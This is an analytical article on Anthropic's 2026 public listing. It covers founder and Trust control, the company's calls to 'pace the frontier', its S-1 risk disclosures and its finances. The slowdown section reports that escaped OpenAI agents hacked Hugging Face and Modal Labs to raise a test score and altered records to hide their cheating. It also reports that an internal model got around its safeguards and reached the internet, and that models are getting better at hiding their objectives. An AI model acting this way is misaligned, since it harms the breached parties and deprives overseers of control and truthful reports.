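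Ordinary investors also lost a guaranteed seat on the board. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors and said it would represent their views "into the future." After the listing, shareholders elect three directors in the general vote, where the founders hold a majority of the votes. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* named two of the three as Dario and Daniela Amodei, with the third still to be chosen in late September.

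### Who can overrule whom

One of Mowshowitz's main takeaways from the S-1 is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, though he doesn't say how large a majority they need. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mention only that employees' Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters." Anthropic created Class E immediately before the listing. The stock gives employees no share of profits and no vote in ordinary elections, so its main purpose may well be to let them join the founders in voting to overrule the Trust.

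The missing number matters a lot. If half of the employees were enough, a popular chief executive could probably defeat the trustees easily, whereas an 85% requirement would let a fairly small group of worried employees protect the Trust. It also matters whether the founders and employees can reverse a single decision or must permanently change the Trust's powers, since people might hesitate more over a permanent change.

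With that gap, the division of power looks like this:

| Who | Whom they elect or appoint | Whom they can remove or overrule |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees | New trustees and four of the seven directors | The directors they elect |
| The seven founders, by majority | Three of the seven directors | All other shareholders in the general vote, and the Trust if enough employees agree |
| Employees with Class E stock | Nobody | The Trust, together with the founders |
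| Public shareholders | Nobody, unless the founders are deadlocked | Nobody |
| Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | Nobody | Nobody |
| The board | The chief executive | The chief executive |

The Trust's power over the board may be narrower than the table suggests. Zinner notes that filling one of its four seats requires additional approval. Four is the smallest majority on a board of seven, so if that approval must come from the founders or their directors, the trustees can't fill a majority of the board without their cooperation.

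The founders also get advance notice of new trustees, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing one, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board. Advance notice lets the founders argue against a candidate but doesn't let them veto one.

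The Trust should become more important once the Class F share is gone. Class T has no expiry date, and the trustees would still elect most of the board. The directors would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at one annual meeting. Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose. The people who join the Trust in the next few years may therefore have more influence over Anthropic's conduct later than they do now.

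### Protection from investors, or from the founders?

The case for founder control is clearest when the founders want to slow down and investors don't. Suppose Anthropic withheld a model for a year and its share price fell by half. At many public companies, a large fund could ask other shareholders to help it elect new directors who would release the model. At Anthropic, the fund would lose that vote unless the founders were divided. Public investors would have little reason to complain, because a draft of the prospectus quoted by The Jerusalem Post warns of decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests."

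But the Trust already provided much of this protection. Because it controlled four of the seven board seats, outside investors couldn't have taken over the board even if they had won the other three. The Class F share adds control over those three seats and over other shareholder votes, such as those on most mergers. It may also help protect the Trust from investors who want to weaken it. These additions are useful for a company worried about takeovers, but they are smaller than a reader might expect from the 50.1% figure.

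Extra votes for founders are also fairly common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement spreads power more widely than some others, because Dario Amodei can't overrule shareholders unless three of his six colleagues agree with him. But the seven, two of whom are siblings, left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, so their judgments are less independent than those of seven people chosen separately.

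Critics worry more about what happens when the founders themselves want to go too fast. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, stressed that nobody could outvote the seven founders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, acknowledged that this might protect long-term research but said it also gives a small group great influence over how people can use AI.

Outside shareholders sometimes push for more caution. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls its shareholder votes, and for years the company resisted activists who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. If Anthropic's founders became careless, some of its shareholders might well ask for better safeguards, and the 50.1% would protect the founders from those shareholders too.

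The founders also have a lot of money at stake. At the listing price, each one's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would cut each founder's personal loss to about $400 million. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but it doesn't make the founders indifferent to the price. Their chosen charities would lose the other $1.6 billion, and a generous founder might care about that more than about a personal fortune.

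Employees have similar interests, since many own ordinary shares in addition to any Class E stock. The people who can overrule the Trust would therefore usually gain from a higher share price. This is a weakness in the design, because the trustees' lack of a stake in Anthropic was the main reason to trust them with a decision to slow down, and people with large stakes can now overturn that decision.

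The older rules had a similar weakness, because founders and investors could jointly change the Trust, and both groups owned stock. Under the new rules, the founders need the agreement of employees instead of investors. That may be a slight improvement, because employees know more than investors about what Anthropic's models can do, and many joined because of its safety reputation. But employees depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, and may find it hard to side with outside trustees against the founders.

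So far, the founders have done more to earn trust than the trustees. They held back Claude in 2022 and kept their limits on military use when investors wanted a settlement. But they also dropped the pledge to pause when it began to threaten the company's position, so their record is less reassuring about whether they would accept a very expensive delay. The Trust hasn't publicly faced a comparable test, and for much of its history it has left empty some of the board seats it was entitled to fill.

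The Trust would face its hardest test if its directors dismissed Amodei for moving too fast. The founders could try to rally the employees behind him. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly supported their chief executive when its board dismissed him in 2023, and he returned within days. Anthropic's trustees would have to convince enough of the company's staff that the danger was real, probably while the share price was falling and without being able to publish the most sensitive evidence.

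## Calling for an industry-wide slowdown in 2026

A lab could delay much more easily if its rivals had to delay too, because it wouldn't lose customers to them in the meantime. Anthropic repeatedly called for an industry-wide slowdown between June and November 2026. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same months, so critics suspected it mainly wanted to protect its lead.

### The June report

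Anthropic first made the request on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*, a report by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. They described how much of its work Anthropic had handed to Claude. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

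Claude had also become good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on. If AI took over that job too, it could design its own successors, which Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement.

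Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. It added that if labs could verify one another's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided that other developers near the frontier did the same. Labs in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Clark told CNN that AI developers had a gas pedal but no brake, Quartz reported.

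"I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He also saw no great leap in AI writing more code, which he thought showed only that the technology was helpful. Later evidence has weakened this view of AI coding. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

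### The Hugging Face break-in and the petition

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents, which had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. More than 1,200 of them worked together, dividing up tasks on a message board and altering records to hide their cheating, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). Some recognized that what they were doing was unethical but carried on.

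That month, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier." They urged the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development, and said competition was too intense for any lab to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

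### Amodei's September plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He called for slowing the improvement of AI's abilities, without halting it, so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down.

One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he feared that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and argued that every frontier lab should act as if this one had happened to it.

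He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because labs could not have made good use of the time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own, deceive people in any significant way or carry out cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is in tension with Anthropic's own 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, although that pledge was meant for more dangerous models than the company had at the time.

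Only one of the three steps in his plan was a unilateral commitment, which Anthropic would keep whatever its rivals did:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each lab with access like an employee's, check that it keeps its safety promises and report incidents | Nobody else: Anthropic committed to this alone, and asked governments to require it of other labs |
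| Coordination among democracies | Labs adopt common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Rival labs, and governments where competition law stands in the way |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, and ways to check compliance | Governments on both sides |

Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Democracies therefore couldn't slow down by much more than a year on their own, and a two-year slowdown would require China's cooperation or a longer lead. Amodei also wants to keep strict controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the lead but probably won't make China more willing to cooperate.

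### How rivals and the government replied

The heads of the largest labs endorsed the essay within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In June, Giansiracusa had said Musk would never slow down. Musk's post didn't promise any action, so it doesn't prove Giansiracusa wrong.

Altman went further, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

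Others were hostile. Parekh recalls that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with the call for a slowdown and that Washington called it a hoax. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the appeal was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they cover.

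On September 29 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Amodei later described the accord as advocating steps similar to his own. But a company could keep this pledge by hiring a firm that visits occasionally, which is much less than letting outsiders watch a model during training.

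### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted quickly on its unilateral commitment. It announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On October 15, it announced that it had started giving METR access similar to that of an Anthropic employee. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

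Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had objected to the idea before most of this happened. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that bank examiners can do their job because the government requires banks to let them in and can fine those that misbehave, whereas evaluators invited by a lab have no such power behind them. He expected that evaluators who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn would eventually apply for jobs there, and that if the company's backers paid them as much as the staff, they wouldn't be independent. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

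The worry about jobs is realistic, since a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had left for a senior post at Anthropic a month earlier. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism about money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company pays Accenture itself but has said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

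METR's first reports under the new arrangement suggest that Karpf was too pessimistic about METR's independence but right that it would have little power. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment of its July models, but when Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, METR could only disclose the redactions. If a law had been in place, a regulator might at least have seen the redacted evidence.

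### The November proposals and Anthropic's own measures

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He also listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The table compares the two.

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does without it | What outsiders could confirm by early December |
|---|---|---|
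| A risk assessment each time a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months | The reports are public, with parts removed |
| Tests by the government or licensed third parties, who could block releases and internal training | Works with outside testers, but has announced no power for them to block anything | Anthropic has named several of its evaluators |
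| Embedded evaluators | Hosts a team from METR and works with Accenture and SecureBio | METR has published its first findings |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve the next one | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | Very little so far |
| Thresholds that block the training or release of models without matching gains in safety | Delayed training its next model and paused releases of new frontier models | Very little before January |

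Amodei considered two ways to slow the development of frontier AI. The government could limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, or it could stop them from training and releasing stronger models until their safeguards catch up. He was more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards labs for making their technology safer, CyberScoop reports. If Congress gave it the power, a federal AI center could decide when a pause was necessary.

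Anthropic delayed both pretraining and the general release of new frontier models, and some early reports treated these as a single delay. It pushed back pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. It wants to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and gave no end date. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The training delay is stricter than the earlier restrictions on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could still use in its own research.

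Amodei reported moving dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. According to Nolan, those moving include several senior leaders. These moves could be among the biggest sacrifices on the list, since skilled researchers are scarce and every lab wants them to build better models. Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but that figure means little without knowing how serious the problems were.

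The 14-day wait is much weaker than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. If a lab finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, it would have to rely on its previous model about 16% of the time with a 14-day wait and two-thirds of the time with a 60-day wait. With a 90-day wait, each model would be out of date before it could help. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and so trigger the wait, although its embedded evaluators may be able to check.

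The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait partly to investor pressure, but there is no sign that investors asked for it, and competition alone could explain it. A voluntary wait slows only Anthropic, while a law would slow every leading lab, so the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much more caution Anthropic will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. The day before the essay came out, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

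### Does a slowdown favor the leader?

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. He says every proposal in the September plan benefits Anthropic, which was then winning the race. The June report had the same problem, since Anthropic had confidentially filed for its listing days earlier.

A permanent freeze would suit whoever was ahead, but the speed limit proposed in November would be hardest on the lab with the best model. It would have to wait before using its main advantage, while labs too far behind for the law to cover could keep going. Karpf has a better case on testing and evaluators. Anthropic already has both, so a law requiring them would impose fewer new costs on it than on most of its rivals.

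Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That was an overstatement even in September, when Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. By November he was asking for inspectors who could stop Anthropic from training a model. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. Both would expose Anthropic to lawsuits and stricter rules, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to protect its lead, although the company gives up little by supporting a law that Congress hasn't passed.

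Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that the whole campaign is marketing, because rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may also have moved the price.

Many people who worry about AI safety think Anthropic is doing too little. On the day of its market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay because he thought the industry was gambling with people's lives.

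### A promise that depends on rivals

In June, Anthropic promised to slow down if other labs did, but no system existed for checking whether they had, so the company could carry on as before. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that no such system would work, in which case Anthropic would never have to keep its promise. Companies and governments would have a strong incentive to cheat, it argues, and nobody could force a powerful country to comply.

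Anthropic had conceded much of this, writing that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that arms-control systems took decades to build. In its defense, it argued that one lab could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what to do next.

That argument is reasonable when applied to a long pause. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would soon lose any lead it had. But the argument doesn't rule out shorter delays, which Anthropic and OpenAI have each made without waiting for the other to agree. Anthropic delayed model training in November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its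 safeguards and reached the internet.

A conditional promise to slow down can still be useful if each lab would prefer a joint slowdown to winning a dangerous race, as their leaders implied in September. The main obstacle would then be doubt about whether the other labs will keep their word. Embedded evaluators could reduce that doubt if every lab had them and let them publish their findings. But Axios compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. If that comparison is right, promises are worthless unless someone can enforce them.

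The delays so far are short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Almost nine six-week delays would add up to one year. A lab that delayed for a year on its own would lose a lead of a few months long before the year was over.

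## What investors were told when Anthropic went public

Between Amodei's September essay on pacing and his November proposals for a speed limit, Anthropic had to explain its plans to potential investors. It published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times, most recently on November 17, according to the personal finance site SmartAsset. Unlike the 2023 deck, the S-1 was public, and investors who lose money can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. Anthropic therefore could not easily tell investors one thing and the public another, though it could still choose what to emphasize.

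### Mission and profit

On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic told investors that its directors must balance profit against other interests, but it did not say there that the mission comes first. Elsewhere it warned that its decisions could hurt shareholders financially, even in the long term. Investors were therefore warned that Anthropic would not always put profit first, but they had no assurance that it would prioritize safety.

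Anthropic was bolder about the benefits of AI. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's belief that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease, and the company's statement that Claude has already begun to make biological discoveries. Mowshowitz found much of this familiar from the company's public statements.

Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei publicly emphasizes how much revenue and how much of its lead Anthropic has given up to be cautious. But in the S-1, Mowshowitz thinks, the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A company whose caution was mostly for show might reassure investors this way, but so might a sincere one that wanted a good price for its shares.

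### Catastrophe as a risk to shareholders

A researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention to the danger of AI in September, and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would address that possibility in a share offering, and they listed it among the risk factors. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern about existential risk.

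Anthropic warned investors that Claude increasingly does the company's research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that a flaw in one Claude model could pass into the next, "compounding across successive versions."

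Nolan suggested that Anthropic's risk disclosures might be the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions are fair, since the filing is startling compared with other companies' filings but restrained compared with Anthropic's own essays. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public.

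Warning shareholders about human extinction probably cost Anthropic very little, because it gave them almost no reason to prefer other companies' shares. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who believed him would value Anthropic's shares less, but would also value every other company's shares less, since all shares would be worthless after such a catastrophe.

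A smaller disaster would be worse for Anthropic's shareholders than for other investors. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In September, Amodei had feared that a group of rogue AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Anthropic's models did that and a court held the company responsible, the damages could use up all its cash. Shareholders therefore have a selfish reason to want some caution. But they can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so any damage beyond what the company can pay falls on other people.

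Anthropic also warned investors that its positions could hurt it politically. It said the Pentagon dispute could seriously harm its reputation even if it won in court, and Nolan counts possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing. Amodei presents the same dispute to the public as a sacrifice for safety. The two accounts are consistent, and the warning to investors helps confirm that the company saw a real risk.

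### An admission that grew over two weeks

Zinner's comparison of the versions shows that Anthropic revised one passage twice before the listing. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold.

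Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of that decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public could read the amendment, but few people besides investors and reporters check securities filings. In this case, the rules on selling shares seem to have made important safety information public sooner than Anthropic's own policy did.

In the November 2 version, Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) from the Chinese site IT之家. It was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control of the work. The article also reports sceptics' view that a prospectus is partly advertising, and that a company may gain by hinting that its AI will soon improve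 itself.

Readers can reasonably suspect that Anthropic's warning about acceleration was meant to excite investors, because faster progress is a danger but could also mean higher sales. But if that had been the only aim, Anthropic would not have needed to admit that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration.

### "Closing the loop"

In a public report in June on AI that builds itself, Anthropic had used the phrase "closing the loop" for a future stage in which AI agents can build and train models, so that Claude could continuously improve Claude. The company warned that this might raise the risk of people losing control of AI.

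In October 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic told investors that closing the loop was its core business plan and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The company's 2023 deck had a similar winner-take-all premise, but it emphasized what the leaders stood to gain rather than what would happen to a company that fell behind.

Companies routinely warn in a prospectus that falling behind would hurt them, so the claim may be partly a legal precaution. Mowshowitz says most of an S-1 is repetitive boilerplate, but he considers this one of the parts that matter. Anthropic had also already handed much of its coding and research to Claude, which fits the plan he describes.

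Anthropic told investors that it must close the loop, but it also asked Congress to slow the loop down. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, which would restrict the activity Anthropic told investors it must pursue. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic mainly fears that a rival will close the loop first, because a common rule would hold back rivals too. Investors and the public heard the same thing about the need for a common rule. Mowshowitz found that, in the filing, Anthropic was willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted the rest of pacing to apply to the whole industry.

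The claim about rivals still makes a long delay harder. If the company's leaders believe that failing to close the loop means losing, they will see almost any long pause the company takes alone as a threat to its survival. Shareholders who read the filing may believe the claim even if the leaders don't fully believe it.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect it from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It added that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay may have been the six-week one that Amodei described on November 30, since the length and the reason match. If so, investors could have read about it before they bought shares.

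### Revenue, profit and computing bills

By the time it went public, Anthropic's ordinary business was close to breaking even or better, depending on the measure. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives revenue and computing costs from the S-1. The last column is the product of the two.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs as a share of revenue | Approximate cost |
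|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% | $430 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% | $7.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. It still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $1.7 billion. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's report that the company made $1.6 billion in the half-year by its own adjusted measure. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion.

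The computing commitments are much larger than any of these sums. Mowshowitz and Parekh both put them at roughly $800 billion, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more. 虎嗅网 counts more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, including about $115 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. The totals probably differ because they include different contracts.

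Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. About 83% of its 2025 revenue came from charges based on use, which lets many customers cut their spending as soon as they find a better model. So far, existing customers have increased their spending to about nine times what it was a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. But because Anthropic's bills are fixed and its income is not, it would be in trouble if growth stopped.

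At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in revenue a year. The Associated Press put its computing and infrastructure commitments for the next 12 months at $70 billion. If revenue over those months were 50% above the third-quarter rate, at $102 billion, Anthropic would have about $32 billion left for everything else. If revenue stayed flat, it would be about $2 billion short of meeting those commitments, before salaries and other expenses.

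If Anthropic could adjust its computing costs to stay at 48% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, it would have $53 billion left with the higher sales and $35 billion with flat sales. A year without growth would then be disappointing but easily affordable, whereas the fixed contracts make it dangerous.

Anthropic signed its computing contracts because having too little computing power is also expensive. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a PitchBook analyst named Rolfes explained before the filing that a company short of capacity has to limit customers' use, temporarily turn away new customers or buy scarcer chips elsewhere. The deal with SpaceX's xAI division is more flexible, since PitchBook noted in June that either side could end it on 90 days' notice. That would help Anthropic cut costs during a slowdown, but it also lets a direct competitor withdraw the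 capacity. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

The commitments could also weaken Anthropic's interest in the industry-wide slowdown it has called for. Anthropic wouldn't lose customers to American rivals in such a slowdown, but it would still have to pay for computing power it had ordered because it expected fast growth. But each model would also stay competitive for longer, and the company could use more of its chips to serve customers instead of training the next model. Whether it gained or lost overall would depend on demand for existing models.

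### How much delay the cash could cover

Anthropic's reserves reduce this pressure. It had about $131 billion in cash before the listing, which then raised about $92 billion from the public sale and $26 billion from business partners, before fees. The total, about $249 billion, would cover bills of $70 billion a year for about three and a half years, even with no sales. The bills will probably rise, but a lab that stops training can keep selling its existing models.

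A six-week delay is small by comparison. If all of Anthropic's growth comes from new models and continues at the third-quarter rate of 45% every three months, pushing that growth back by six weeks would leave sales about 16% lower than without the delay. At the third-quarter level, the loss would be about $2.7 billion a quarter, or roughly 1% of the cash.

Cash can't protect the share price in the same way. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year, and who thinks a six-week delay only postpones the company's success by six weeks, should value the shares about 2% lower, a drop of some $30 billion. If the investor thinks the delay also reduces the chance of success by a tenth, the shares lose another 10%, or $150 billion.

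So the harm to shareholders depends much more on whether a rival can use those six weeks to get permanently ahead than on the sales lost in the meantime. Anthropic told investors that it would lose if it didn't close the loop, which gave them a reason to treat a delay as the kind that lets a rival get permanently ahead.

### The price investors paid

Investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling. On November 18, the company priced them at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) called it the largest listing in history. The main sale of 980 million shares came to $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders. The total rose when the banks bought their extra shares.

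Trading began the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, so Anthropic could probably have charged more. At the opening price, it would have received about $27 billion more for the shares it sold in the main offering. The price then fell from that peak and closed at $97.17 on one day in November, 17% above the offer price.

Anthropic's reputation for caution once put off some investors. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) recalls that he was slow to take the company seriously as a business because it seemed like a more cautious, less commercial version of OpenAI. Fast growth has evidently removed that doubt for most buyers. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period a year earlier.

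Analysts saw safety mainly as a business risk. Morningstar asked Rolfes about reports of AI models going rogue, and he treated them as a real issue for investors. PitchBook included governance in its scorecard. Such analysts may welcome safety work that prevents a lawsuit or a ban, but they have less reason to welcome a delay that protects people who will never be customers.

### Would shareholders put up with a costly delay?

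Strong demand shows that Anthropic's terms didn't frighten investors away. They bought shares that gave them little power over the company, despite the training delay disclosed in the prospectus, and after they had the chance to read that the company might put other interests ahead of theirs. A board that wanted to slow down for a few weeks could therefore argue that shareholders knew what they were buying.

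But nobody can observe what investors would have paid for a less cautious Anthropic. Its caution may have raised the price, left it unchanged, or lowered it by less than growth raised it. Many investors probably treated the warnings as standard legal language. The people who bought in November can also sell at any time, so buying didn't commit them to anything.

The high price suggests that Anthropic could have made a firmer commitment, such as a minimum safety budget, and accepted a somewhat lower share price. Even at $70 a share, the bottom of the earlier range, it would have raised about $67 billion from the shares it sold in the main offering. It could have defended accepting less money because it must balance profit against a public benefit.

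The third quarter gives a rough idea of how investors react to slower growth. When news of the results came out before the listing, prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the fall was small because people already knew that the company's models had compared badly with OpenAI's for a while. At the listing valuation, 4% is about $60 billion, even though revenue still grew by almost half that quarter. A quarter with no growth would presumably have caused a much larger fall.

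The rise in the shares on November 30 is weak evidence about investors' patience, partly because of the encryption rumors. Also, if the training delay was the same one described in the prospectus, some investors already knew about it, and the news was mostly the pause in releases and Amodei's proposals for the rest of the industry.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask whether Anthropic would keep the power to pause a release after missing a revenue target. Anthropic hasn't faced that situation as a public company. Its known delays came when sales were growing fast or, in 2022, before it had any sales. Its current pause in releasing new frontier models has no announced end date. If Amodei kept that pause in place when the company was about to report a weak quarter, investors would have to decide how much money they were willing to give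 up for caution.

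## How OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence handled the same pressure

OpenAI has been raising money from investors since before Anthropic existed, and it has changed its legal structure twice to do so. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. Both have faced Anthropic's problem of staying cautious while raising money, but under different rules, so comparing the companies helps show how much those rules matter.

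### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without enough time for safety. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

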